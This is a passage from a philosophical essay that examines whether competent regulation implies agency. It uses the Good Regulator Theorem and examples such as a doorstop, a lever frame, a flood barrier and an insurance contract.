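Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, rescue Conant and Ashby's slogan for every good regulator by changing what it means to have a model. They first choose which joint states of the regulator and its environment count as good, such as those with a room temperature between 19 and 25 degrees. The regulator is a good one if there is a non-empty set of good states that the pair never leaves once inside. Call this set K. When the regulator is in state x, an observer can interpret it as believing that the environment is in one of the states

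ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in K}

Virgo and colleagues prove that these "beliefs" change consistently as the regulator acts and receives new readings. Their proof covers systems without randomness that change in discrete steps. It applies to a thermostat and to an animal that regulates its own temperature, but also to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes, and they call this model trivial. The model for a lever frame is slightly less trivial. When lever 2 is reversed, we can interpret the frame as believing that signal 1 is at danger, and when lever 1 is reversed, that signal 2 is at danger. Virgo and colleagues stress that the observer chooses the interpretation, so the model belongs to the observer as much as to the regulator.

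This creates a dilemma for the argument from competence. If "model" is used in this broad sense, the second premise is true, but the third implies that a doorstop is an agent. If a model must be something the regulator has stored or learned, as in the results of Wentworth and of Richens and colleagues, the third premise is more plausible, but the second holds only for regulators that face varied tasks or changing conditions.

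The third premise is doubtful even in the demanding sense. A flood barrier might close whenever a forecasting program with an excellent model of the sea predicts a surge of more than three metres. If engineers later divert the river so that closing the barrier floods the town, the barrier will still close. It therefore fails the causal test of agency, and its forecasts give it no reasons of its own. Richens and colleagues likewise claim only that an agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent uses that model to plan.

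Competence and agency are still connected. Richens and Everitt describe agents much as Kenton and colleagues do, so the ability that requires a decision-maker to learn a causal model is close to the one the causal test detects. A system that kept controlling an outcome through many kinds of change would probably count as an agent by that test, and would also have a causal model.

The first premise is true of that kind of control, but not of final control in general. The insurance contract has final control over one payment, but it doesn't regulate anything well. If a new dam upstream leaves the farmer's fields dry in a rainy June, the contract will return the money to the insurer instead of paying the farmer.
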